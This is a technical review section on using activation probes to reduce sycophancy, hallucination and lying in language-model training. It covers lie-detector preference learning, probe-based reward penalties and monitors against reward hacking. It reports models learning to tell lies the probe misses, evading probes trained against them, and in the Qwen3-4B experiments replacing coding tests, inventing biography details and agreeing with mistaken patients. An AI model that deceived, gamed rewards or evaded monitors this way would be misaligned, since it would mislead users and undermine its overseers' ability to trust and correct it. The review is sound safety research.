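Steering a model towards truth may not make it less sycophantic. Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along a "truthful" direction from inference-time intervention, an earlier method by Li and colleagues that also steers attention heads. Accuracy rose on both the first and the second answers, but the model abandoned correct answers as often as before. Steering along the sycophancy direction made the model give in less often, with little effect on accuracy. A developer who wants both improvements would probably need both directions, but Genadi and colleagues did not test them together.

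A gain in accuracy after steering doesn't show that a model has become more honest. The model may have been mistaken before, rather than lying, if it represented popular misconceptions as true and steering made it rely on them less. To show that steering makes a model more honest, a tester needs questions that the model answers falsely even though it represents the truth internally.

Role-play supplies such questions, but the result is discouraging. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models said that 41 to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3 to 6% without it. The readings of truth probes on these falsehoods also shifted towards "true". But removing the truth directions undid only 0 to 13% of the role's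 effect, which suggests that the role did not change the models' answers mainly by changing what they represented as true.

Ghosh then fitted a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18% of the role's effect on them. The role must therefore affect the answer mainly through some other feature of the activations that correlates with the probe's direction. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences. He says he is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism.

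A probe might also classify more statements as true because an unusual prompt makes it unreliable. *When role playing do models believe what they say* controls for this by comparing false statements that a historical figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. If the probe's readings rise only for statements the figure would have believed, unreliability is unlikely to be the cause.

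Ghosh's experiments used only linear probes, and removing a direction is a different intervention from adding one. Adding a large enough multiple of a direction might change the model's answer even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction to produce it. But removal is particularly risky for a developer who uses the same direction to check the result, because a probe that reads it will stop responding to the falsehoods while the model continues to assert nearly all of them.

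## Putting a probe's score into the reward

Steering has to run every time the model does. A developer can instead leave the activations alone and use a probe's score to decide which answers to reward during training.

### A penalty for sycophancy

The penalty that Papadatos and Freedman subtract from the reward comes from a probe on the activations of the reward model, recorded while that model processes a chatbot's answer. If R is the ordinary reward and S is the probe's sycophancy score, the adjusted reward is

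R′ = R − λS,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. S is the probe's weighted sum before the sigmoid, so it is positive for answers that look sycophantic to the probe and negative for the others. A negative score raises the reward.

R and S are on unrelated scales, so λ has to convert one into the other. The researchers generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and calculated how much R and S varied among comments on the same poem. They then set

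λ = 0.75 × (average standard deviation of R) / (average standard deviation of S).

This makes the penalty vary three-quarters as much as the ordinary reward, so the reward has more weight. For example, if R typically varies by 1 and S by 3, λ is 0.25.

Suppose a user is proud of a weak poem and the chatbot has three possible replies. The last four columns give the adjusted reward for different values of λ.

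| Reply | R | S | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Frank | 1.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Evasive | 0 | −7 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

At λ = 0.25, the flattering reply scores 2.0 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 and the frank one scores 1.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. The frank reply ranks above the flattering one at any λ above about 0.07. But at λ = 0.5 the evasive reply scores highest, because the probe gives it the lowest sycophancy score, even though the ordinary reward model scores it far below the other two.

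### Choosing among 32 answers

Papadatos and Freedman built a set of about 400 labelled examples for the probe. The first 100 were answers to opinion questions, with agreement labelled sycophantic, but a probe fitted on these alone penalised all agreement. They therefore added 100 examples about whether a film review was positive, in which agreeing with a user who was right counted as good. They also had GPT-4 write 106 answers, which they checked by hand. The remaining 92 examples were comments on poems. At layer 16, the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

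The researchers tested the penalty on 300 poems. A chatbot, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. They measured sycophancy as the percentage of comments that became warmer when the user claimed to like the poem, minus the percentage that became warmer when the user claimed to dislike it. A chatbot that ignores the user's opinion scores about 0, and a completely sycophantic one scores 100. Another chatbot, Starling-LM, scored 63 without any selection, because its comments became warmer for 70% of the poems the user claimed to like and 7% of those the user claimed to dislike.

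With the plain reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, sycophancy rose as the number of candidate comments increased, but with the adjusted reward it fell. The penalty also reduced sycophancy with a second reward model, Starling-RM, but Starling-RM's plain reward already reduced it, so that model had no bias toward sycophancy for the penalty to correct.

The test was fairly easy for the probe, since its training examples included comments on other poems. In those examples the sycophantic comments were positive or negative and the good ones were neutral, so the probe may partly penalise strong opinions of any kind, even deserved enthusiasm for a brilliant poem. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the selected comments were still useful, and they left the trade-off between control and performance to later work.

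Selecting among answers also leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. To keep the benefit, a developer has to generate and score many answers to every question. The experiment is still relevant to training, because Shapira and colleagues proved that selection and RLHF act in similar ways. Both make a model's existing high-reward answers more common. Picking the best of N answers multiplies an answer's probability by

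N × u^(N−1),

where u is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With 32 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile of reward becomes about 23 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile 1.2 times as likely, while one at the median practically disappears. But training can continue for much longer than a choice among 32, and can reach answers that the original model would almost never write. A probe that works on ordinary answers may fail on those.

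A single λ also applies the same penalty to every question, although the penalty needed varies. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy is itself a penalty on agreement, but its size depends on how much the reward favours endorsing the user's error. For light training, their formula implies a penalty roughly equal to the average reward of answers that endorse the error minus that of answers that correct it. No penalty is necessary where corrections already score higher, as they did on most of the questions these researchers tested. A fixed λ still penalises agreement on those questions, and it can only do harm on questions where the user is right.

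### When single answers look innocent

A penalty on answers works only if the sycophancy is visible in them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it mostly isn't. The open model OLMo 3 becomes much more sycophantic during a training stage in which it learns to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. Yet a judge model detected sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

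The likely cause is that, in most pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and OLMo may pick up this difference even from answers on unrelated subjects.

Adjusting the reward for each answer reduced sycophancy only as much as a lower learning rate would have done, and it interfered just as much with what the model learned from the pairs. Filtering out suspicious pairs did no better. The feedback on poems that Papadatos and Freedman studied was a more favourable case, because flattery of a poem is visible in the comment itself.

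### Rewarding corrections of false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes as the main reward in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B. A hallucination, in which a model presents a false claim as fact, need not be a lie. But like subtle sycophancy, it is hard for raters to detect, because few can check the 60 or so claims in a long answer. The researchers name sycophancy as a possible later target.

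A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to questions on history, medicine, law and other subjects. Gemini extracted about five million claims from them, checked each one twice by searching the web, and found 1.14 million unsupported. Gemma then had to defend, correct or withdraw each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without introducing a new one. The method therefore depends on detecting a very large number of failures, although a model can do this.

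With these labels, the researchers fitted four probes, which are small neural networks rather than linear probes. The first locates claims in an answer, and the second estimates whether each claim is false, with an AUROC of 0.94. The third grades corrections and the fourth grades retractions. Training then repeated the following steps:

1. The model in training writes long answers.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes the text, and the first two probes flag claims that are probably false.
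3. The model makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim.
4. The frozen copy processes these attempts, and the grading probes score them.
5. An update to the model's weights makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

In one answer, for example, the trained model wrote that Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series titles, then added "actually, let me check that" and changed the number to seven.

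The reward depended on both the probe's score and the frozen copy's judgment of the text. An unreadable attempt lost 0.2, and a vague one earned nothing. A specific correction earned the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, while a specific retraction could earn at most about 0.6. Without the lower maximum for retractions, the model would probably have learned to retract everything, since withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it.

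Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes. Probes are cheaper because those labels are bought once, and the trained probes then do the scoring.

### How much the training contributed

The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the trained model running together with the probes. When the probes flag a claim, the system makes 32 attempts at a correction, picks one with the help of the grading probes, and inserts it into the answer before the model continues. The next table separates the contributions, as percentages of the untrained model's false claims.

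| Arrangement | Avoided through training alone | Avoided after seeing earlier corrections | Corrected or withdrawn, minus new errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, corrections inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| The same, choosing from 32 attempts | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

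Without probes at run time, training reduced false claims by only 10%, from about 17.5 per answer to 15.8. Even this reduction was a side effect, because the reward applied to the corrections and not to the original answers.

Inserting corrections into the text made the largest contribution. A model that has just corrected itself makes fewer false claims afterwards, perhaps because it becomes more cautious or no longer builds on the error. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that much of this benefit doesn't depend on training. The untrained model already avoided about a quarter of its false claims this way.

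Training improved the quality of the corrections a lot, and by more than repeated sampling did. The untrained model successfully corrected or withdrew 17% of the false claims that the probes caught. Choosing from 32 attempts raised this to 31%, and choosing from 256 raised it to 34%. The trained model reached 52% with a single attempt, and choosing from 32 added only three points. Most of the improvement from training came from retractions, which rose from 13% to 36% of the caught claims, while successful corrections rose from 4% to about 17%.

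The same results suggest a risk in using this method against sycophancy. The probes wrongly flagged slightly more than one true claim per answer. The model stood by 37% of these claims before training and almost none afterward, probably because the reward favored corrections and retractions but gave the model no reason to defend a correct claim. The prompt told the model that a grader had flagged the claim, so the model had in effect learned to give in whenever someone questioned it. The 58% figure already counts these mistakes as new errors, but a developer should still test whether such a model also abandons correct answers when a user objects, and should reward it for defending them.

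Prasad and colleagues looked for other damage and found little. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. In blind comparisons, Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also supplied the labels and graded the final results. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes would have learned the same mistake, and Gemini would have graded it as a success. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk, but they could have missed errors that are hard to notice.

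### Why the probes read a frozen copy

If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the score can improve in two ways. The model can write better text, or its weights can change so that the same text produces different activations. Having the probe read a frozen copy of the model prevents the second, because the copy always computes the same activations for the same text.

In the earlier two-number example, a flattering answer has the activation (5, 6), which gives a reading of 7.8 along the sycophancy direction and an estimated probability of sycophancy of 0.92. Suppose training shifts the model's activation for that answer to (2, 2). A probe on the model being trained would now give a reading of 2.8 and a probability of 0.08, although the user sees the same flattery. The frozen copy still computes (5, 6), so a probe on it still gives 0.92. Papadatos and Freedman's design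 has the same protection as long as the reward model stays fixed, because their probe is applied to the reward model and not the chatbot.

*EDIT* (2026), which trains a model to mark students' work, freezes the copy for this reason. The training penalty depends on the model's estimate, after each step of its reasoning, of the mark it will give. If the copy were not frozen, the model could lower the penalty by shifting this internal estimate without marking any better. *EDIT* also checked whether the frozen copy still described the trained model, and found that the two models' estimates stayed close, about twice as close as after ordinary reinforcement learning.

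In a similar check, Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on the trained model's own activations and used the scores to choose among 32 attempts. About 55% of the caught false claims were corrected or withdrawn, the same as with scores from the frozen copy. After training, a developer can therefore run the probes without keeping a second model in memory. Fel and colleagues also report an advantage for a frozen copy, in their case for reducing harmful answers. At the same level of usefulness, a fixed direction in a frozen copy led to less harmful answers than probes updated during training, and it left the trained model easier to monitor.

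Freezing does not stop the model from writing text that the probe misjudges. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that this was the first kind of evasion to appear when they penalised a model with a probe. Prasad and colleagues limited this risk in several ways. Their judges rejected unreadable or vague text, and the cap of 0.95 removed any reward for pushing the probe's score to an extreme. They also used a KL penalty, a training term that discourages a model from drifting from a reference model's behaviour. But they replaced the reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty limited drift within each stretch and not over the whole run. They found no sign of evasion after 360 steps, but they acknowledge that longer training might change this.

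A developer can also use the score to filter answers instead of penalising them. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen copy of the model to detect reasoning written largely for show. If the average score exceeds a threshold, training ignores the answer, even if it is correct. When the probe flags a good answer by mistake, the model doesn't learn from that answer, whereas a penalty would teach it to avoid similar ones. Training still favours answers that the probe fails to flag.

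An accurate probe can also be useless as a reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a frozen copy to train a model that writes practice tasks, points out that a probe may classify held-out examples well but give almost the same score to everything the current model produces. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts, so such a probe provides almost no signal. A developer can check for this before training by sampling the model's answers and measuring how much the reward varies. The same check would be useful for a sycophancy probe, which may easily separate obvious flattery from frank answers but fail to distinguish between mildly flattering ones.

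A frozen copy's greatest limitation is that it has access only to the text. This matters little for hallucinations, because the original model may already represent a claim about Babe Ruth as false, whoever wrote it, but it matters much more when the trained model lies about itself. If training gives a model a hidden goal that it then denies, the frozen copy processes the denial without having the goal, and its activations may contain no sign of a lie. Detecting that lie may require a probe on the trained model's own activations, but researchers disagree about using such probes in training because the model may learn to evade them.

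## Using a probe to send suspicious answers to expert labellers

A probe can also be used earlier in training, when people compare the answers a reward model will learn from. Experts who can recognise a lie are too expensive to check every answer, and cheaper labellers may prefer the lie because it sounds better. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests using a probe to decide which answers the experts see.

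### How the scheme works

The scheme, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector (SOLiD), has four steps:

1. Experts label a small share of the answers as truthful or deceptive. In the main experiments this share was 5%.
2. The developer fits a linear probe on those answers.
3. The probe scores the remaining answers. Experts judge the ones it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
4. A reward model learns from all these judgements, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on it.

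The developer doesn't use the probe after the third step, so no answer earns a reward just for a low probe score. Like a probe on a frozen copy, this probe reads the original model's activations. But the scheme still creates an incentive to lie, because cheap labellers reward any lie the probe misses. If those lies share a feature, the reward model can learn to favour that feature.

Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 examples. Each example has a system prompt containing several facts, at least one of them sensitive, then a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the model is a phone app whose faulty filter has recommended age-inappropriate content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident,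 while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%. They used 3,250 examples to fit the probe and set its threshold, 58,500 to train the models, and another 3,250 to test them.

These examples were constructed, so nobody had to detect a model lying. They are also easier than the cases the scheme is meant for, because the system prompt exposes every lie. The shorter account of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the 2026 follow-up, acknowledges that a monitor reading the text would outperform a probe on these examples. The experiments therefore show how a model responds to imperfect labels, but provide little evidence about whether a developer needs a probe to find such lies.

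### When lying pays

A formula took the place of the labellers. Cundy and Gleave assigned a reward of 2 to a lie that the probe misses, 1 to the truth, and −1 to a lie that the probe catches. They then picked the preferred answer in each pair at random, with

chance that the lie wins = e^(reward of the lie) / (e^(reward of the lie) + e^(reward of the truth)).

A missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a caught lie does so 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the second figure, but their formula gives 12%, which is also the figure in *Scaling Trends*.)

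Suppose the probe catches a share p of lies, and a model lies without regard to which ones it catches. The model's average reward is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p,

which exceeds the reward of 1 for the truth only if p is below one third. At a catch rate of 70%, lying at random earns −0.1 on average. The standard reward model learns from comparisons and never receives these numbers directly, but that hardly changes the result. If it couldn't tell missed lies from caught ones, it would favour lies only where they won more than half of the comparisons, which requires a catch rate below about 38%.

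Yet in the main experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, models lied in the great majority of their answers at catch rates up to about 70%. A lying model gets more reward than a truthful one only if more than two-thirds of its lies pass the probe, and at a 70% catch rate only 30% of the lies in the data do. So the models had learned to favour lies that the probe misses, not just to lie in general. The probe's scores support this. After training with a probe that caught 57% of the lies in the data, one model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of its answers scored below the threshold.

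### Catch rate, training method and KL penalty

Whether training produced an honest model depended mainly on how many lies the probe caught, whether the model learned from its own answers, and how strong the KL penalty was.

| Training method | Lies in the data that the probe caught | Model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 22% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
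| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

Each figure for a trained model comes from 100 prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The researchers labelled 100 of these answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 91. On a second look, they decided that three of the nine disagreements were their own mistakes.

With on-policy training, models were mostly honest at catch rates above about 80%, but lied in over 85% of their answers once the rate fell below about 70 to 75%. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) calls this a backfire effect, because adding a weak probe can make a model far more deceptive than it was originally.

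A high catch rate helps partly because it leaves the reward model few missed lies to learn from. The training data contain 58,500 lies, of which a probe misses about 17,550 if it catches 70% and about 2,900 if it catches 95%. With fewer examples, the reward model has much less evidence of what missed lies have in common, although a chatbot that found such a lie would still be better off telling it. This can't be the whole explanation, because lying can increase much more than the reward model's ability to recognise missed lies. Cundy and Gleave also tried a more powerful reward model, which learned directly from the assigned rewards. When the catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies it recognised rose from about 35% to about 55%, while the share of answers that were lies rose from about 25% to about 90%. With this reward model, the probe also had to catch more lies before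 training produced honest models. A probe that is good enough today may therefore not be good enough for a reward model that learns faster.

The on-policy method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so the model can learn which of its own lies earn a high reward. The off-policy method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains only on the preferred and rejected answers already in the data. At realistic catch rates, models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their answers.

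That is safer than GRPO's worst result, but it isn't clearly better than the original model, which lied 22% of the time. DPO seems mostly to have reproduced the balance of the labels. At a catch rate of 80%, the lie gets the preferred label in about 24% of comparisons, and a model that lied at that rate would look much like the ones DPO produced. Developers also have a reason to avoid DPO, since on-policy methods usually produce better models.

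The KL penalty mattered most when the probe was weak. At a catch rate of about 68%, on-policy training with a very small penalty produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a larger penalty sharply reduced that share. At a catch rate of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference, and almost none with DPO. The penalty protects honesty only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker ones.

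Even with the most deceptive models, many of the lies the probe missed still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more honest answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking for missed lies with a monitor that was not used in the labelling.

### Larger models

The scheme could have worked better or worse with larger models. Their activations separate lies from honest answers more cleanly, which helps the probe, but their reward models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. In the first study, on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the results were too noisy to show a trend. *Scaling Trends* extended the test to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during training so that models of every size drifted about equally far from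 their reference models.

At a catch rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B model. An answer counts as undetected deception if a judge considers it deceptive and the probe, at a fixed strict threshold, doesn't flag it. The researchers trained the 405B model only once at each setting, but for catch rates of 80% and above, the downward trend remains significant when that model is excluded. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

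Part of this trend arises because larger models were more honest to begin with. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they invent facts, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. In most of the experiments, the final rate of undetected deception depended about equally on how deceptive the reference model was and how strongly the reward model preferred missed lies to honest answers. At catch rates up to 80%, larger reward models preferred missed lies more strongly, as the researchers had feared, but the greater honesty of the larger reference models made up for it. A large model that began less honest might not show the same improvement.

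The follow-up also suggests that the original judging was too lenient. Its own judge counts misleading omissions as deception. For one 8B model trained at a catch rate of 70%, the share of answers labelled deceptive was 74% under the new judging instructions and 57.5% under the old ones. A person who didn't know which instructions had produced which label agreed with the new label in 28 of the 33 cases where the two differed. Some of the answers that Cundy and Gleave counted as honest may therefore have been evasive. Both figures are well below the 85% or more that they reported at similar catch rates, so the abrupt change they found may depend on details of the training.

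### How many expert labels the scheme saves

Experts work at two points in the scheme. They first label answers at random until they have found enough lies to fit the probe, and later they review what the probe flags. If f is the share of answers that are lies, Cundy and Gleave calculate the total as

(lies needed to fit the probe) / f + (number of answers) × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)),

where TPR and FPR are again the true and false positive rates. The table applies this to 120,000 answers and a probe that catches 80% of lies. The false positive rate is 1% for a probe fitted on 3,000 lies and 5% for one fitted on 300. The last column gives the average reward for a lie if the developer dropped the probe and had experts check the same number of answers at random. Lying pays if this is above 1.

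| Answers that are lies | Lies used to fit the probe | Labels to find them | Labels for flagged answers | Total | Reward for a lie under random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 48,600 | 54,600 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10,680 | 40,680 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 300 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 | 1.55 |

With the probe, a lie gets an average reward of −0.4 in every row, provided the model doesn't learn which lies the probe misses. The probe isn't needed in the first row, which is close to the actual experiment. Experts would see 46% of all answers there, enough to remove the incentive to lie even if they picked the answers at random. Random checks also have an advantage over a probe, because a model can't learn to predict them.

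The scheme is worth its complexity when lies are rarer and the probe needs few expert labels to fit, as in the last row. There, 18,000 random checks would cover only 15% of the answers, and the model would gain by lying. In the second row, finding lies to fit the probe uses almost three-quarters of the expert labels. Cundy and Gleave conclude that a less accurate probe fitted on fewer examples can be the better choice.

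A language model generated the lies in DolusChat on request, so the dataset doesn't show how much work it takes to find lies for training a probe. A developer who starts from a chatbot's real answers has to find the first few hundred or few thousand lies in them before training the probe. Using the probe to choose which answers experts check then reduces the number of further lies they have to recognise.

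### Rejecting flagged answers without review

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version, uses no experts after the probe is fitted. It gives every flagged answer the reward of −1, whether or not the answer is a lie. In the first row of the table, this would save the 48,600 labels for flagged answers and leave only the 6,000 for fitting the probe.

This version is risky because the developer punishes honest answers that the probe flags by mistake, which teaches the reward model about the probe. In a preliminary test, Cundy and Gleave found that it worked about as well as the full scheme at catch rates of 50 to 90%, but deception rose again above 90%, where false alarms became common. *Scaling Trends* did not reproduce that rise. At catch rates of 90% and above, both versions left roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception. They also gave similar results on the 8B Llama model with a badly matched probe that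 flagged about half of all honest answers.

The arithmetic of the labels makes that last result less surprising. Suppose a probe catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 50% of honest answers. When it flags both answers in a pair, they get the same reward and the choice between them is random. The labels are noisier than with expert review, but over all pairs the honest answer still wins about 69% of the time, compared with 87% if experts review the flagged answers. The same may not hold in ordinary data, because DolusChat always pairs one honest answer with one lie. In a pair of honest answers, a false alarm would make the worse one more likely to win.

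### Probes fitted on other data

A developer who has no labelled lies from the task at hand must fit the probe on lies from elsewhere. *Scaling Trends* tested this by labelling DolusChat with probes fitted on MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to misstate facts, and on 612 simple true and false statements. Models trained with these probes were about as honest as those trained with a matching probe, especially at high catch rates, but the probes raised many more false alarms. The table gives the false alarm rates at a catch rate of 90% and the number of needless expert reviews each would cause among 50,000 honest answers.

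| Model family | Data used to fit the probe | Honest answers flagged | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 150 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 1,850 |
| Llama | True and false statements | 14% | 7,000 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 950 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 21,500–33,500 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the mismatch, because the other data sets are also smaller, with 3,244 examples in DolusChat and at most 990 from MASK. But size can't explain why probes trained on much the same MASK data worked tolerably on Llama and very badly on Qwen, so a developer has to check how well a probe transfers on each model, using labelled lies from the new task.

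How well a probe works depends on who wrote the text it was fitted on, as well as on the subject. DolusChat's replies come from other companies' models. When the researchers replaced the training answers with ones Llama had written, but kept the probe fitted on the original replies, the probe flagged more than half of the 8B model's truthful answers at high catch rates. Fitting the probe on Llama's own answers largely solved the problem. The researchers got these answers mostly by asking Llama to deceive and having a judge model check the result, so they didn't need to catch it in a lie. This produced a usable pair of answers for about 90% of the prompts.

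Those instructed lies are a poor substitute for uninstructed ones, because the probes missed almost all of the lies that nobody asked for. Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a lie earns 1.73 on average if the probe catches 9% of lies, which is the rate for the 8B model. That is well above the reward for the truth, so a model could gain by lying without learning which lies the probe misses. To catch more uninstructed lies, a developer would have to fit the probe on examples of them. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are such lies, experts would have to label about 30,000 answers to find 300, and they must be able to recognise the lies.

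## Whether probes keep working when a model is trained against them

The designs described so far run the probe on a frozen model, so the probe can't detect anything the trained model learns later. Wong and colleagues instead tested a probe that reads the activations of the model being trained, with the probe's score affecting the training. The probe may then stop detecting the behaviour even though the model continues it.

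In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained by reinforcement learning on three tasks whose rewards contained a loophole. In a coding task, the model could replace the tests that checked its program. It could get a higher reward in a biography task by inventing details, and in a medical task by agreeing with a mistaken patient. The model was not prompted to exploit these loopholes, but it learned to exploit all three when trained without a monitor. Each condition was run with ten different random seeds because runs with the same settings can end differently.

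### Agreeing with a mistaken patient

The medical questions came from a website where doctors answer patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a leading question to follow each one, suggesting a correct diagnosis half the time and a plausible but wrong one otherwise. For example, a question about which everyday habits harm the teeth is followed by one asking whether smoking doesn't actually strengthen the gums. A judge model compared each answer with the doctor's. An answer scored 1.0 if it matched the doctor's, 0.5 if it didn't match but agreed with the patient's suggestion, and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 score simulates a rater who values accuracy but also likes agreement. In a blind check of 50 verdicts, human judgements matched the judge model's on 48.

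The best strategy under this reward is to learn the right answers, but agreeing is easier. When the patient is wrong, agreeing always gets a reward of 0.5, while an independent answer gets an average reward roughly equal to its chance of being right. Before training, the model got about 25% of the standard questions right, so agreeing brought about twice the reward. During training, it also began to validate patients' worries and use phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, although the reward was not designed to encourage either.

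The researchers fitted the probe on answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, so they didn't need sycophantic medical answers. During training, they subtracted 1.0 from the reward of every answer the probe flagged. This plain penalty did not reduce sycophancy, and the probe's low detection rate is enough to explain why. It flagged 18% of sycophantic medical answers and 10% of other medical answers. After the penalty, agreeing with a mistaken patient still earned about 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 on average, compared with 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 for an independent answer.

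Wong and colleagues then made three changes:

- They lowered the threshold, so that the probe flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others.
- They dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them.
- They replaced hard questions with easier ones. The model initially got 56% of the easier set right.

Sycophancy was now 22.4 percentage points lower than after unmonitored training, and about the same as after training without the loophole. Performance on questions without a suggestion from the patient was 1.2 points lower.

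This is a surprisingly good result for a probe with an AUROC of only 0.65 on medical answers, but not all of it is due to the probe. The 22.4 points are measured against unmonitored training on the standard questions, so they include the effect of using easier questions. That effect could be large, because even without a probe, a model that is right 56% of the time earns slightly more reward by answering independently than by agreeing with a mistaken patient. The performance measure also leaves out patients whose suggestion is right, so it can't show whether the model became needlessly contrary, though the full reward for correct answers would discourage that.

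### Probes compared with a judge

A language model that read only the answers did slightly better than the probe in the medical task and far better in the biography task. Its instructions described reward hacking and the grading process in general terms but didn't name the loophole. The redesigned judge was a more capable model with a lower threshold, and it too benefited from easier problems. The table gives the percentage-point change in the rate of reward hacking compared with unmonitored training.

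| Task | Monitor | Plain version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, the redesigned judge did not reduce performance, so the main reason to prefer the probe there is that it costs less to run.

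In the biography task, the model earned reward for the number of checkable claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supported and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counted double, which created a loophole. Unmonitored training reduced the share of supported claims from 23% to 11%. The share was 32% after training with the redesigned judge, but still 11% after training with the redesigned probe. In a test, the probe had caught 68% of answers that exploited the loophole, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

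Prasad and colleagues' probes worked much better against false claims, but they were trained on the model's own answers. The biography probe was trained on someone else's collection of hallucinations and had an AUROC of 0.68 on the biographies.

### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

A monitor's errors do more damage in training if they follow a pattern. Suppose two monitors each miss 30% of sycophantic answers in a test before training. One misses them at random, so the model can't escape detection more often by flattering in a different way. The other misses every sycophantic answer of one kind, and reinforcement learning can make that kind more common until the monitor misses most sycophantic answers.

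Wong and colleagues showed this in the coding task. They knew which programs cheated, so they simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and even 70% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as the real probe and judge, although before training the probe had been 76% accurate and the judge about 86%.

When errors are random, 90% accuracy is enough because honest attempts then earn more than cheating on average. A program that compiled earned 0.5, passing the tests added 3.0, and a flag subtracted 3.0. Cheating therefore earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and was flagged by mistake 10% of the time, so it earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. By the same calculation, cheating earns more once accuracy falls below about 83%. The 70% monitor still did as well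 as the real ones, which indicates how much patterned errors reduced the real monitors' effectiveness.

A test before training also failed to identify the best judge. Four language models performed similarly when judging a fixed set of programs, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The final model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with the best judge, GLM 5.1, and 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped one of the two judges tested this way and hurt the other.

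Easier problems also helped in the coding task, with or without a monitor. When the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. When it could solve 49%, only 60% did, and cheating started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems hardly changed the outcome, so they had not just delayed the cheating. Easier problems probably helped because they gave the model more honest successes to learn from.

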